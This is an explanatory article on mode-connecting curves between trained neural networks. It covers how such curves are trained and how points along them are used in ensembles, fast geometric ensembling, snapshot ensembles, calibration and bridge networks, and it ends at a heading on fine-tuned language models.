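# Using Mode-Connecting Curves to Build Ensembles and Robust Models

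## What are mode-connecting curves, and how can their points be used?

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Each set of weights defines a network and is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, usually millions in total. The loss surface is the training loss as a function of that point. A mode is a point of low loss found by a training run.

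Training begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same task end at two different modes. In 2018 two groups found that a curve of low loss can usually join the two modes, and that every point along it is a complete network that does the task about as well as the endpoints do. Researchers call this mode connectivity. Before then, they usually pictured each mode at the bottom of its own valley in the loss surface, with high ground in between. Because a curve between two trained networks contains any number of others, researchers can average the predictions of several to make an ensemble, or use the curve to arrive at one good network.

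### Why the straight line fails

Two modes w₁ and w₂ can be joined by a curve of low error even when error is high on the straight line between them, (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂ with t running from 0 to 1. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* with two copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network misclassified about 7% of the test images. In the middle of the line, the error rate was 90%, the same as random guessing. On a curve they trained between the same endpoints, it never exceeded 7.01%.

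Other image classifiers behaved similarly. The numbers below are the highest test errors (%) at the endpoints and on each kind of path. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Network and data | Endpoints | Straight line | Bezier curve | One-bend chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
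| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

The Wide ResNet's chain is unusual because its worst point has more than twice the test error of its endpoints, even though the training loss stays low along the whole chain. The method aims for low training loss along a path, which does not guarantee that every network on the path does well on new data.

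The standard measure of the obstacle on a path is the loss barrier, which Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines for the straight line as

max over t of L((1 − t)w₁ + tw₂) − ½(L(w₁) + L(w₂)),

where L is the loss. In words, it is the highest loss on the path less the average loss of the two endpoints. When the barrier on the straight line is about zero, the two modes have linear mode connectivity. A basin is a low-loss region whose networks are joined by straight low-loss lines.

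A barrier can separate two trained networks even when they start from the same weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave two copies of a network identical initial weights and varied only the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. For every network except the smallest, a LeNet that reads handwritten digits, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing. The barrier vanished only when the copies had shared the early part of their training, which was the first 3% for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Barriers arise partly because hidden units can swap places without changing what a network computes. The same weight may therefore have unrelated roles in two networks, and the average of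 its two values may suit neither.

### How to train a curve

Garipov and colleagues keep w₁ and w₂ fixed and train the path between them. The path φ(t) has one additional set of weights, θ, as large as a whole network, and the procedure adjusts nothing else. They use two shapes. A polygonal chain with one bend runs straight from w₁ to θ and then straight on to w₂:

φ(t) = 2(tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁) for t from 0 to 0.5,

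φ(t) = 2((t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ) for t from 0.5 to 1.

A quadratic Bezier curve is smooth:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

The Bezier curve leaves w₁ in the direction of θ, bends away before reaching it, and ends at w₂. Because θ is only a control point for this curve, the network with weights θ may be useless. The polygonal chain does pass through θ, so θ is one of the networks on that path.

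The quantity to minimise is the loss averaged over the path, with t uniform between 0 and 1:

ℓ(θ) = E[L(φ(t))], t ~ U(0, 1).

Training then repeats four operations:

1. Draw one value of t at random.
2. Compute the weights φ(t) from w₁, θ and w₂.
3. Run a batch of training examples through the network with those weights and find the gradient of its loss, exactly as in ordinary training.
4. Multiply the gradient by the share of θ in φ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) on the Bezier curve, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

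A single t per step is enough because the resulting gradient is right on average. Equal intervals of t may cover different distances along the curve. Averaging the loss over distance would be more natural, but its gradient is intractable for Bezier curves, and Garipov and colleagues found the two averages nearly equal on every curve they built. One pass through the data usually takes less than one and a half times as long as for a single network. Training both endpoints, which must be done first, takes more computation than this added time per pass.

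Networks with batch normalisation need one more step before a point on the curve can be tested. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and standard deviation. These statistics come from the current batch during training, and an ordinary network uses running averages from training at test time. A network at φ(t) has no such averages, because training kept switching between values of t. Garipov and colleagues therefore pass the training data through the network once more to compute them, so an ensemble of fifty points needs fifty extra passes. The VGG-16 in their curve experiments had no batch normalisation, so stale statistics cannot explain its 90% error on the straight line.

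### A case small enough to work by hand

In a simple example, a "network" has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is (x² + y² − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The two modes are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on this circle. The straight line between them runs through (0, 0), where the loss is 1. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is also 1.

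A Bezier curve with its control point at (0, 2) has the formula φ(t) = (1 − 2t, 4t(1 − t)). At t = 0.5 this is (0, 1), which lies on the circle and has loss 0. At t = 0.25 it is (0.5, 0.75). The squares of these coordinates add up to 0.8125, so the loss is (1 − 0.8125)², or about 0.035. The worst points on the curve, near t = 0.15 and t = 0.85, have loss 0.0625, while the control point, which is not on the curve, has loss 9. The average loss over t is about 0.025, compared with 0.53 for the straight line.

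Suppose the control point has reached (0, 1) and the next training step randomly draws t = 0.5. The curve is then at (0, 0.5), where the slope of the loss in the y direction is 4 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 1) = −1.5. The share of θ at t = 0.5 is one half, so the slope with respect to the control point is −0.75, and a step of size 0.1 moves the control point to (0, 1.075). Many such steps bring it close to (0, 2.12), where the average loss is lowest, at about 0.019. This point is slightly beyond the value above.

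A control point at (0, −2) would have worked just as well, connecting the endpoints through the lower half of the circle. Curves between real networks are not unique either. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks with different random seeds, and the bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, when the endpoints were only 50 apart. Unlike on the circle, where the low-loss region is visible, the only way to find it in millions of dimensions is to train a curve and measure the loss along it.

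### Discovery, and how firm the finding is

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently made the same discovery at the same time in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using AutoNEB, a method from molecular physics. AutoNEB places a series of intermediate networks between two modes and moves each one downhill on the loss surface, but only at right angles to the path, so that none slides back towards a mode. It inserts another network wherever the loss between two neighbours is still too high. On deep networks, the test error along the finished paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. The barriers shrank as networks became wider and deeper.

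Draxler and colleagues explain the lack of barriers by spare capacity, which they illustrate with a tiny network that computes "one or the other but not both" using two hidden units. Swapping the units gives a second, equally perfect network, but any continuous change from one network to the other passes through weights that get at least one case wrong. A third hidden unit makes an error-free change possible. The spare unit first takes on the function of one of the original two, the network then stops using that unit while its weights change, and the process repeats until the two have swapped. Modern image classifiers have many spare units. Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an argument from plausibility, and they have no formal account of when barriers disappear.

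*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents a newer method that starts with individual layers. It moves some of the first network's layers a small distance towards the second network, rescales each layer so that its weights keep their original spread, which averaging would otherwise shrink, and then trains briefly until the loss is low again. The method repeats these steps thousands of times, adding layers in roughly the order in which data flows through the network, until it reaches the second mode. It worked on several newer architectures, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and a small transformer for images. In at least ten runs on each of three main test cases, the training loss stayed below 0.1.

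Finding a path this way takes a lot of computation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the training data, while training an endpoint took 30 passes. The search also produces a long list of separate networks, whereas three sets of weights describe a whole Bezier curve. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose even though the training loss did not, which matters for anyone who wants to use the networks between the endpoints.

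Tian and colleagues also dispute part of the 2018 evidence. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two networks with identical starting weights. Tian and colleagues did this for VGG-16 and compared the resulting networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, but they were all below 0.08 when the networks were trained from different seeds. When Tian and colleagues used the released method to connect the two networks trained from different seeds, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15, close to half the loss of an untrained network.

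This is a serious warning about the released code, but it does not establish what happened in the original experiments. Garipov and colleagues state that their endpoints had different random initializations and that they ran the curve experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the script in question uses PyTorch. Two runs from one seed are also less trivially connected than Tian and colleagues suggest, since Frankle and colleagues found error at the level of random guessing on the line between such pairs. The failed attempt with unrelated networks is harder to dismiss, but it covers only one pair, and someone should repeat it on many.

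AutoNEB can also be unreliable. In four runs with its standard settings, Tian and colleagues got peak training losses between 0.52 and 1.65 for a ResNet-20, while Draxler and colleagues had reported 0.03 in 2018. The comparison is not quite fair, because Draxler and colleagues searched among ten modes and replaced bad direct paths with detours through other modes. But Tian and colleagues' test matches the situation of someone who has only two networks to connect.

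Studies in other settings give stronger evidence that the paths exist than that any particular method finds them reliably. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) examines networks trained from two random starts to satisfy physical equations. The loss had a high barrier along the straight line between them but was flat along a quadratic Bezier curve. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used the layer-wise method to find paths between independently trained models that add numbers modulo 97. Accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the paths and varied little over ten repetitions. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) adapted the same method to connect one pair of diffusion models, which generate images, and one pair of small models that match images with captions. These are all small systems by current standards.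 Most of what researchers know about using the points on a path comes from classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

The most direct way to use a good mode-connecting curve is to build a curve ensemble, which runs several networks from the curve on the same input and averages their predicted probabilities for each class. This requires one run per network. Alternatively, one can choose a single point on the curve, or average the weights of several points, to get one network that needs only one run.

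Averaging the predictions of two good networks is safe even if the networks lie far apart in weight space. Averaging their weights can fail because it gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, where the loss is 1 in the toy case and VGG-16 does no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Weight averaging therefore makes sense only for networks in the same basin. The midpoint of a trained curve is a different point. On the Bezier curve it is ¼w₁ + ½θ + ¼w₂, and the trained θ keeps its loss low.

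A path of accurate networks can also be useless for an ensemble. In a classifier built from ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero) and without batch normalisation, shrinking the weights towards zero, with matching changes to the constant terms, leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Shrinking both modes this way produces two paths that meet at the origin. Except at the origin, every network on these paths is a rescaled version of the endpoint it came from, so it is equally accurate. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction to show that their own curves are different. The training loss rises substantially on the trivial path, and on their curves a network less than halfway along already differed enough from the first endpoint to be as useful a partner as the second endpoint. Ensembles need functional diversity, meaning differences between the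 members' predictions, and distance between their weights does not guarantee it.

An identity for squared error makes the reason exact. Let y be the right answer, qᵢ the prediction of member i, and q̄ the plain average of the M predictions. Then

(q̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ(qᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ(qᵢ − q̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class, where the ideal is 1. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The ensemble predicts their average, 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance, since each prediction lies 0.2 from the average and 0.2² = 0.04.

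The ensemble beats the average member here, but not the better one, whose error was 0.01. Nobody knows beforehand which member will be better on a single example. Over a whole test set, an ensemble can beat all of its members if they are about equally good and err on different examples. If one member is much worse than the rest, the spread it adds may not make up for its error.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and object that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. It holds only for squared error and plain averaging. For the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually minimise, averaging probabilities still never gives a higher loss than the members' mean, but the gain is no longer the simple spread. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the ensemble can do worse than its members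 do on average. If three networks choosing between two classes give the true one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Wood and colleagues conclude that one should balance diversity against the members' quality rather than simply maximise it.

### Error, confidence and temperature

Test error is the share of test examples that a classifier gets wrong, regardless of how confident it was. Negative log-likelihood also reflects confidence. It is the average of −ln p over the test examples, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The value of −ln p is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident mistake leaves the true class with a probability of only 0.01.

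Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a model is right. Among a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins according to confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

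where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. This is the expected calibration error. If 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 in a bin where both are 0.70, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A low value does not make a good classifier. One that gives every class in a balanced ten-class problem a probability of 0.1 has perfect calibration and no use.

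One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. In one training run that Guo and colleagues followed, test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making it more confident, and it also becomes more confident on new examples that it misclassifies.

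Temperature scaling is the usual remedy. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number T before softmax is applied. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write this as multiplication by β = 1/T and explain that β is usually chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples set aside for the purpose. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a single model's predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

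Temperature scaling can change an ensemble's predicted classes if it is applied to the members separately before averaging, but not if it is applied to the average. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two networks give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble predicts A. Applying a temperature of 2 to only the first network lowers its probability for A to 0.75 and the average to 0.475, so the ensemble predicts B.

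Temperature also complicates comparisons. Averaging confident predictions that differ gives a less confident one, so an ensemble of overconfident networks may look better calibrated than any of its members, even if a well-chosen temperature could have improved a single network as much. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats differences in overall confidence as a confounder when comparing models, so it reports results both with and without temperature scaling. A claim that an ensemble gives better uncertainty estimates is stronger if it still holds after temperature scaling.

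### When the test data differ from the training data

All of these measures depend on the test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list biased samples and conditions that change over time among the causes, and point out that users most need to know whether to trust an output when the data has shifted. A temperature chosen on data from before the shift is not guaranteed to work after it, because Guo and colleagues assume that the tuning and test data come from the same distribution.

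Corruption is the mildest and most studied case in image work. The experimenter adds noise, blur or similar damage to ordinary test images. The object in each image stays the same, so error and calibration keep their usual meaning. Corruptions are convenient because the experimenter can choose their severity, but they are artificial.

In a domain shift, the task stays the same but the source of the data changes, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise drawings, or a medical system moves to another hospital. *Shifts* (2021) collects examples from industrial services in weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle movement prediction, because most methods for estimating uncertainty had been developed on small classification tasks. Good performance on artificially blurred images is only weak evidence that a model will handle a domain shift well.

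Accuracy can't measure how a model handles images from unfamiliar classes. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is given a handwritten digit, for example, none of its ten possible answers is right. Out-of-distribution detection instead tests whether the model's confidence is low enough to identify the digit as outside its known classes. A model may do well on this test and badly on blurred images, or the reverse.

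Unlike all of these, adversarial inputs are deliberately designed to cause a mistake. The attacker typically uses the network's own gradient to find a change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size may do almost no harm. A fair test must let the attacker target whatever the defender finally uses, whether the whole ensemble or a single network, because an image built to fool one endpoint of a curve may fail to fool nearby networks only because it wasn't designed to attack them.

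## How are ensembles built from points along a path?

The simplest curve ensemble averages the predictions of evenly spaced networks from a trained curve. Garipov and colleagues independently trained two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100, joined them with a one-bend chain and took fifty networks from it at equal intervals of t. The ensemble misclassified 21.03% of the test images. An ensemble of the two endpoints alone misclassified 22.0%, so adding the networks in between improved accuracy. An ensemble of three independently trained networks misclassified 21.01%.

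A one-bend chain consists of three sets of weights, two for the endpoints and one for the bend, so the natural comparison is with an ensemble of three ordinary networks, which takes the same storage. An ensemble of fifty networks from the chain did about as well as the three ordinary ones.

### Overconfidence between the corners

Accuracy is nearly constant along the chain, but the loss rises towards the middle of each straight segment, on both training and test images. Because accuracy hardly changes, Garipov and colleagues attribute the higher loss to overconfidence. Networks far from the endpoints and the bend assign probabilities closer to 1, sometimes to the wrong class.

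One overconfident network can push the average prediction to the wrong class, so Garipov and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each of the fifty networks before averaging. They softened the predictions most where the loss was highest, and the ensemble's error fell from 21.03% to 20.7%. It misclassified only about 30 fewer images out of 10,000 than three independent networks did, and this result comes from a single chain. They do not report applying the same scaling to the independent networks.

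The ensemble also takes a lot of compute. Besides training the endpoints and the chain, its builder has to make the fifty extra passes for batch normalisation. Computing outputs takes very roughly a third of the work of training on the same images, so these passes take about as much compute as 17 passes of training. The builder can avoid repeating the fifty passes by saving the statistics, but every new image has to go through fifty networks, compared with three for the independent ensemble.

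### How many points are worth having?

Fifty points are probably far more than necessary. Garipov and colleagues also made ensembles of just two networks, one endpoint of a curve and one other point on it, again with ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. With the second network at t = 0.1, the ensemble's error had only begun to fall. From about t = 0.4 onwards, it was as low as the error of an ensemble of the two endpoints.

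In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for the best point on the curve to add to an ensemble that already contains both endpoints. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was the midpoint, and adding more points from the same curve barely helped. They also compared adding a midpoint with adding a third independently trained network on four datasets. Each cell in the table below gives the test error (%), followed by the negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

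| Data | Two networks | Two networks and midpoint | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.93 / 0.233 | 6.97 / 0.227 | 6.63 / 0.216 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.79 / 0.928 | 23.13 / 0.879 | 22.77 / 0.876 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.46 / 1.499 | 33.83 / 1.436 | 33.35 / 1.425 |
| ImageNet | 22.88 / 0.883 | 22.19 / 0.854 | 22.36 / 0.862 |

The midpoint improved the likelihood on every dataset, but a third network was better on all of them except ImageNet. Before training the curve on ImageNet, Yun and colleagues reordered the hidden units of the endpoint networks so that corresponding units matched, but they did not do this on the smaller datasets.

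These networks used a type of normalisation that needs no running statistics, which avoids the extra passes through the data. With batch normalisation, both the gains and the losses were larger. On CIFAR-10, adding all six midpoints to an ensemble of four networks raised the error from 5.35% to 5.57%. On Tiny ImageNet, adding three midpoints to three networks lowered the error from 31.79% to 29.75%. Four independent networks had an error of 31.08%, but the ensemble with midpoints requires running six networks instead of four. Midpoints seem to help more on harder tasks, probably because on easier ones the networks already agree on nearly every image, so a new member has little to correct.

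Using a midpoint doesn't save training time either, because it requires training the curve that the midpoint lies on. Garipov and colleagues therefore did not recommend curve ensembles for practical use and proposed a method that needs less training.

### Fast geometric ensembling

Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) starts from one trained network and does not use a second endpoint or build a curve. Mode connectivity only motivates the method. If low-loss paths run through every mode, and moving a modest distance along a path already gives usefully different predictions, then further training should be able to reach several good and different networks near the original.

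The method works by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate over time so that the network settles. FGE raises and lowers it in short cycles. Let c be the number of steps in a cycle, which must be even, and let

t(i) = (mod(i − 1, c) + 1) / c

be the fraction of the current cycle that is complete at step i. (This t measures time, not position on a curve.) With a high rate α₁ and a low rate α₂, the learning rate at step i is

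α(i) = (1 − 2t(i))α₁ + 2t(i)α₂ for 0 < t(i) ≤ ½,

α(i) = (2 − 2t(i))α₂ + (2t(i) − 1)α₁ for ½ < t(i) ≤ 1.

The rate falls in a straight line to α₂ at the middle of the cycle and climbs back to α₁ at the end. For a cycle of only four steps with α₁ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.0005, the rates would be 0.02525, 0.0005, 0.02525 and 0.05. While the rate is high, the network moves away from where it was and its test error rises. As the rate drops, the error comes down again, and FGE saves a copy of the weights at the lowest point. In outline:

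```
w ← weights of the trained network
ensemble ← empty list
for i = 1, 2, ..., n:
    α ← α(i)
    w ← w − α × (gradient of the loss on the current batch)
    if mod(i, c) = c/2:
        add a copy of w to the ensemble
```

At test time, FGE averages the saved networks' predictions, as a curve ensemble does.

In practice, a cycle lasts two to four epochs (passes through the training data). For ResNet-164, Garipov and colleagues trained normally for 125 epochs and then ran four-epoch cycles for 22 more, which gave six networks. For VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet, they trained normally for 156 epochs and ran two sets of cycles, one from the final network and one from a copy saved at epoch 120. Two-epoch cycles gave 22 VGG-16 networks, and four-epoch cycles gave 12 Wide ResNets.

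FGE seems to follow a low-loss path, although it does not search for one. Garipov and colleagues connected successive saved ResNet-164 networks with straight lines and found that training loss and test error stayed low along each line. Both were even lower between the saved networks than at them. Stochastic weight averaging, which merges such networks into one, is based on this observation.

### Short steps and long jumps

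Cycling the learning rate to collect an ensemble was not a new idea. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, had divided a whole training run into M cycles, each with the learning rate

α(t) = (α₀ / 2) × (cos(π × mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1),

where t is now the step number, T is the total number of steps and ⌈T/M⌉ is the length of a cycle, rounded up. The rate starts each cycle at α₀, falls almost to zero along a cosine curve and then jumps back. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used five or six cycles of 40 or 50 epochs and saved a network at the end of each.

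Huang and colleagues wanted the jump in learning rate to push the network out of one mode and into another. It mostly did, since they found higher error in the middle of the straight line between the last snapshot and most of the earlier ones. FGE takes much shorter steps. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues measured a distance in weight space of about 7 between successive FGE networks and about 40 between successive snapshots. Shorter steps take less training, so FGE can run its cycles only at the end of training and still collect at least as many networks.

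A snapshot ensemble is clearly more accurate than a single network trained for the same time. With a 100-layer DenseNet, another image classifier, it lowered the error from 19.25% to 17.41% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.74% to 3.44% on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of networks saved at regular intervals during ordinary training had an error of 19.30% on CIFAR-100, so the cycles matter. Restarting from random weights in each cycle gave 18.38% on CIFAR-100 but 4.52% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than one fully trained network. The 50 epochs in a cycle are too few to train a large network from scratch, whereas a snapshot benefits from all the cycles before it. With a smaller DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a snapshot ensemble was about as good as an ensemble of two independently trained networks.

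A jump in the learning rate does not always move a network into a new basin. In *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2025), resetting the rate routinely failed to do so for models with small training sets, so the researchers replaced the weights at every reset, which is close to training independent networks.

### Results at equal training budgets

Garipov and colleagues compared FGE with snapshots and with independent training for the same number of epochs. One budget is the number of epochs for training a single network, which is 150 for ResNet-164 and 200 for the other two. With two or three budgets, they repeated each method from new random weights and combined all the networks. The table gives test errors (%), where "independent" at one budget means a single network.

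| Network | Method | CIFAR-100, 1 budget | 2 | 3 | CIFAR-10, 1 budget | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Independent | 27.4 | 25.28 | 24.45 | 6.75 | 5.89 | 5.90 |
| | Snapshots | 26.4 | 25.16 | 24.69 | 6.57 | 6.19 | 5.95 |
| | FGE | 25.7 | 24.11 | 23.54 | 6.48 | 5.82 | 5.66 |
| ResNet-164 | Independent | 21.5 | 19.04 | 18.59 | 4.72 | 4.10 | 3.77 |
| | Snapshots | 20.9 | 19.28 | 18.91 | 4.66 | 4.37 | 4.30 |
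| | FGE | 20.2 | 18.67 | 18.21 | 4.54 | 4.21 | 3.98 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | Independent | 19.2 | 17.48 | 17.01 | 3.82 | 3.40 | 3.31 |
| | Snapshots | 17.9 | 17.30 | 16.97 | 3.73 | 3.54 | 3.55 |
| | FGE | 17.7 | 16.95 | 16.88 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 3.52 |

FGE beat snapshot ensembles in every comparison and independent training in every CIFAR-100 comparison. With one training budget, its advantage over a single network on CIFAR-100 was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The advantage shrinks when the budget is large enough to train several independent networks and ensemble them. With three budgets, it was only 0.13 points for the Wide ResNet.

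On CIFAR-10, independent training had lower error than FGE in three comparisons: with ResNet-164 at two budgets (4.10% against 4.21%) and at three (3.77% against 3.98%), and with the Wide ResNet at three (3.31% against 3.52%). These gaps are between 11 and 21 test images, and Garipov and colleagues give no error margins for the larger budgets. FGE's own error with the Wide ResNet rose from 3.38% to 3.52% when they added a third run, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

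FGE makes up for weaker members by averaging more of them. Its individual ResNet-164 networks were 78.0% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.5% for fully trained ones. They were also more alike, with two networks from one FGE run giving different answers on 14.57% of the test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks. With the compute needed to train three networks independently, FGE produces an ensemble of 18 ResNets, 36 Wide ResNets or 66 VGGs. These ensembles therefore take 6 to 22 times as much computation to use as an ensemble of the three independent networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a comparison of low-compute ensembles for industrial images, points out that snapshot ensembles also need more memory and test-time computation with every added member, as deep ensembles do.

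FGE can also improve a network that someone else has trained. Garipov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with an error of 23.87% on ImageNet, ran FGE for five epochs with two-epoch cycles, and combined the three saved networks with the original in an ensemble. The error fell to 23.31%. Huang and colleagues' best snapshot ensemble had reached 23.33% with two 45-epoch cycles. Their ensemble from three shorter cycles reached 23.96%, hardly better than the 24.01% of a single network. Garipov and colleagues did not report the error after five more epochs of ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the 0.56-point gain comes from the ensemble.

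### A less favourable retest

In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) found almost no benefit from FGE. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, FGE had an error of 21.1%, compared with 21.15% for a single network and 21.6% for snapshots. An ensemble of independently trained networks, which took much more training, had an error of 17.9%.

FGE did far worse when some of the training labels were wrong. After Stern and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels, FGE misclassified 47.9% of the correctly labelled test images, compared with 41.0% for a single network and 36.2% for snapshots. This may be because FGE collects all of its members near the end of training. According to Stern and colleagues, networks often classify a test image correctly partway through training and get it wrong later, particularly once they start to memorise wrong labels. Snapshots include networks from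 before that happens. The single network also had some protection, because the researchers used separate validation images to choose when to stop training it.

The result with correct labels is harder to explain. ResNet-18 is much shallower than the ResNet-164 used in the 2018 experiments, and Stern and colleagues were comparing FGE with their own method, though they say they tuned FGE's settings. Their method searches the training history for earlier copies of the network that correctly classify images the final one misclassifies, and gives each copy a weight chosen on validation images. Its error was 20.6%, only half a percentage point lower than FGE's. The gains that Garipov and colleagues found at one budget may therefore not carry over to other networks.

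### Predicting a point without running it

FGE reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble but not the compute needed to run it. Yun and colleagues addressed this with bridge networks. A bridge is a small network that estimates what the network at the midpoint of a Bezier curve would predict for an image, without running that network.

The bridge takes as input features that an endpoint network has already computed for its own prediction. A type I bridge uses features from one endpoint, and a type II bridge uses features from both. Small bridges need about 5 to 9% of the computation of a full network, and medium ones need about 18 to 25%.

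To train a bridge, Yun and colleagues run each batch of images through the endpoint network to get features and through the midpoint network to get class probabilities. They then adjust the bridge to bring its probabilities closer to the midpoint's. On the smaller datasets, they first blend pairs of training images. Both networks classify the original training images almost perfectly and give nearly identical outputs, so without blending the bridge would learn to copy the endpoint. They skip this step on ImageNet because the networks still make errors on its training images.

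Type I bridges can make one network competitive with two. The table shows the test error and the computation per image relative to a single network. Each added bridge belongs to a different curve.

| Ensemble | Tiny ImageNet: computation | Error (%) | ImageNet: computation | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.00 | 37.34 | 1.00 | 24.15 |
| With one small bridge | 1.05 | 35.42 | 1.06 | 23.54 |
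| With three small bridges | 1.15 | 34.18 | 1.18 | 23.31 |
| With two medium bridges | 1.36 | 33.71 | 1.39 | 22.63 |
| Two networks | 2.00 | 34.46 | 2.00 | 22.88 |

Bridges help less on CIFAR-10, where even four medium ones lowered the error only from 8.22% to 7.71%, compared with 6.93% for two networks.

The savings apply only to running the model, because one network with three bridges requires four trained endpoints, three trained curves and the three bridges. This can still be worthwhile for a model trained once on powerful machines and then run many times on weak ones.

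A bridge sometimes improves an ensemble more than the network it imitates. When Yun and colleagues added a small type II bridge to two networks, the negative log-likelihood was 0.219 on CIFAR-10, 0.868 on CIFAR-100 and 1.394 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.227, 0.879 and 1.436 when they added the real midpoint. The real midpoint was better only on ImageNet, at 0.854 against 0.871. Where the bridge did better, its benefit cannot come entirely from reproducing the midpoint's predictions.

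Two other measurements support this. On Tiny ImageNet, the outputs of a type II bridge matched those of the model at its curve's midpoint with an R² of 0.767, where 1 is a perfect match. Bridges trained for other curves scored 0.720 against the same midpoint, so most of what a bridge learns is not specific to its curve.

Yun and colleagues also trained type I bridges to imitate networks at other points on the curve. A bridge aimed at the midpoint lowered the single network's negative log-likelihood from 1.683 to 1.478. A bridge aimed only a tenth of the way along, at a network that should differ little from the endpoint, lowered it to 1.533, almost three quarters of the midpoint bridge's improvement. It improved error by about half as much as the midpoint bridge did. (The appendix labels these runs as batch-normalised, but the midpoint result is identical to the one from the main runs without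 batch normalisation, so 1.683 appears to be the right baseline.) Much of the benefit in likelihood probably comes from adding any extra network trained on another network's probabilities, and the rest from the position on the curve.

### Curves between fine-tuned language models

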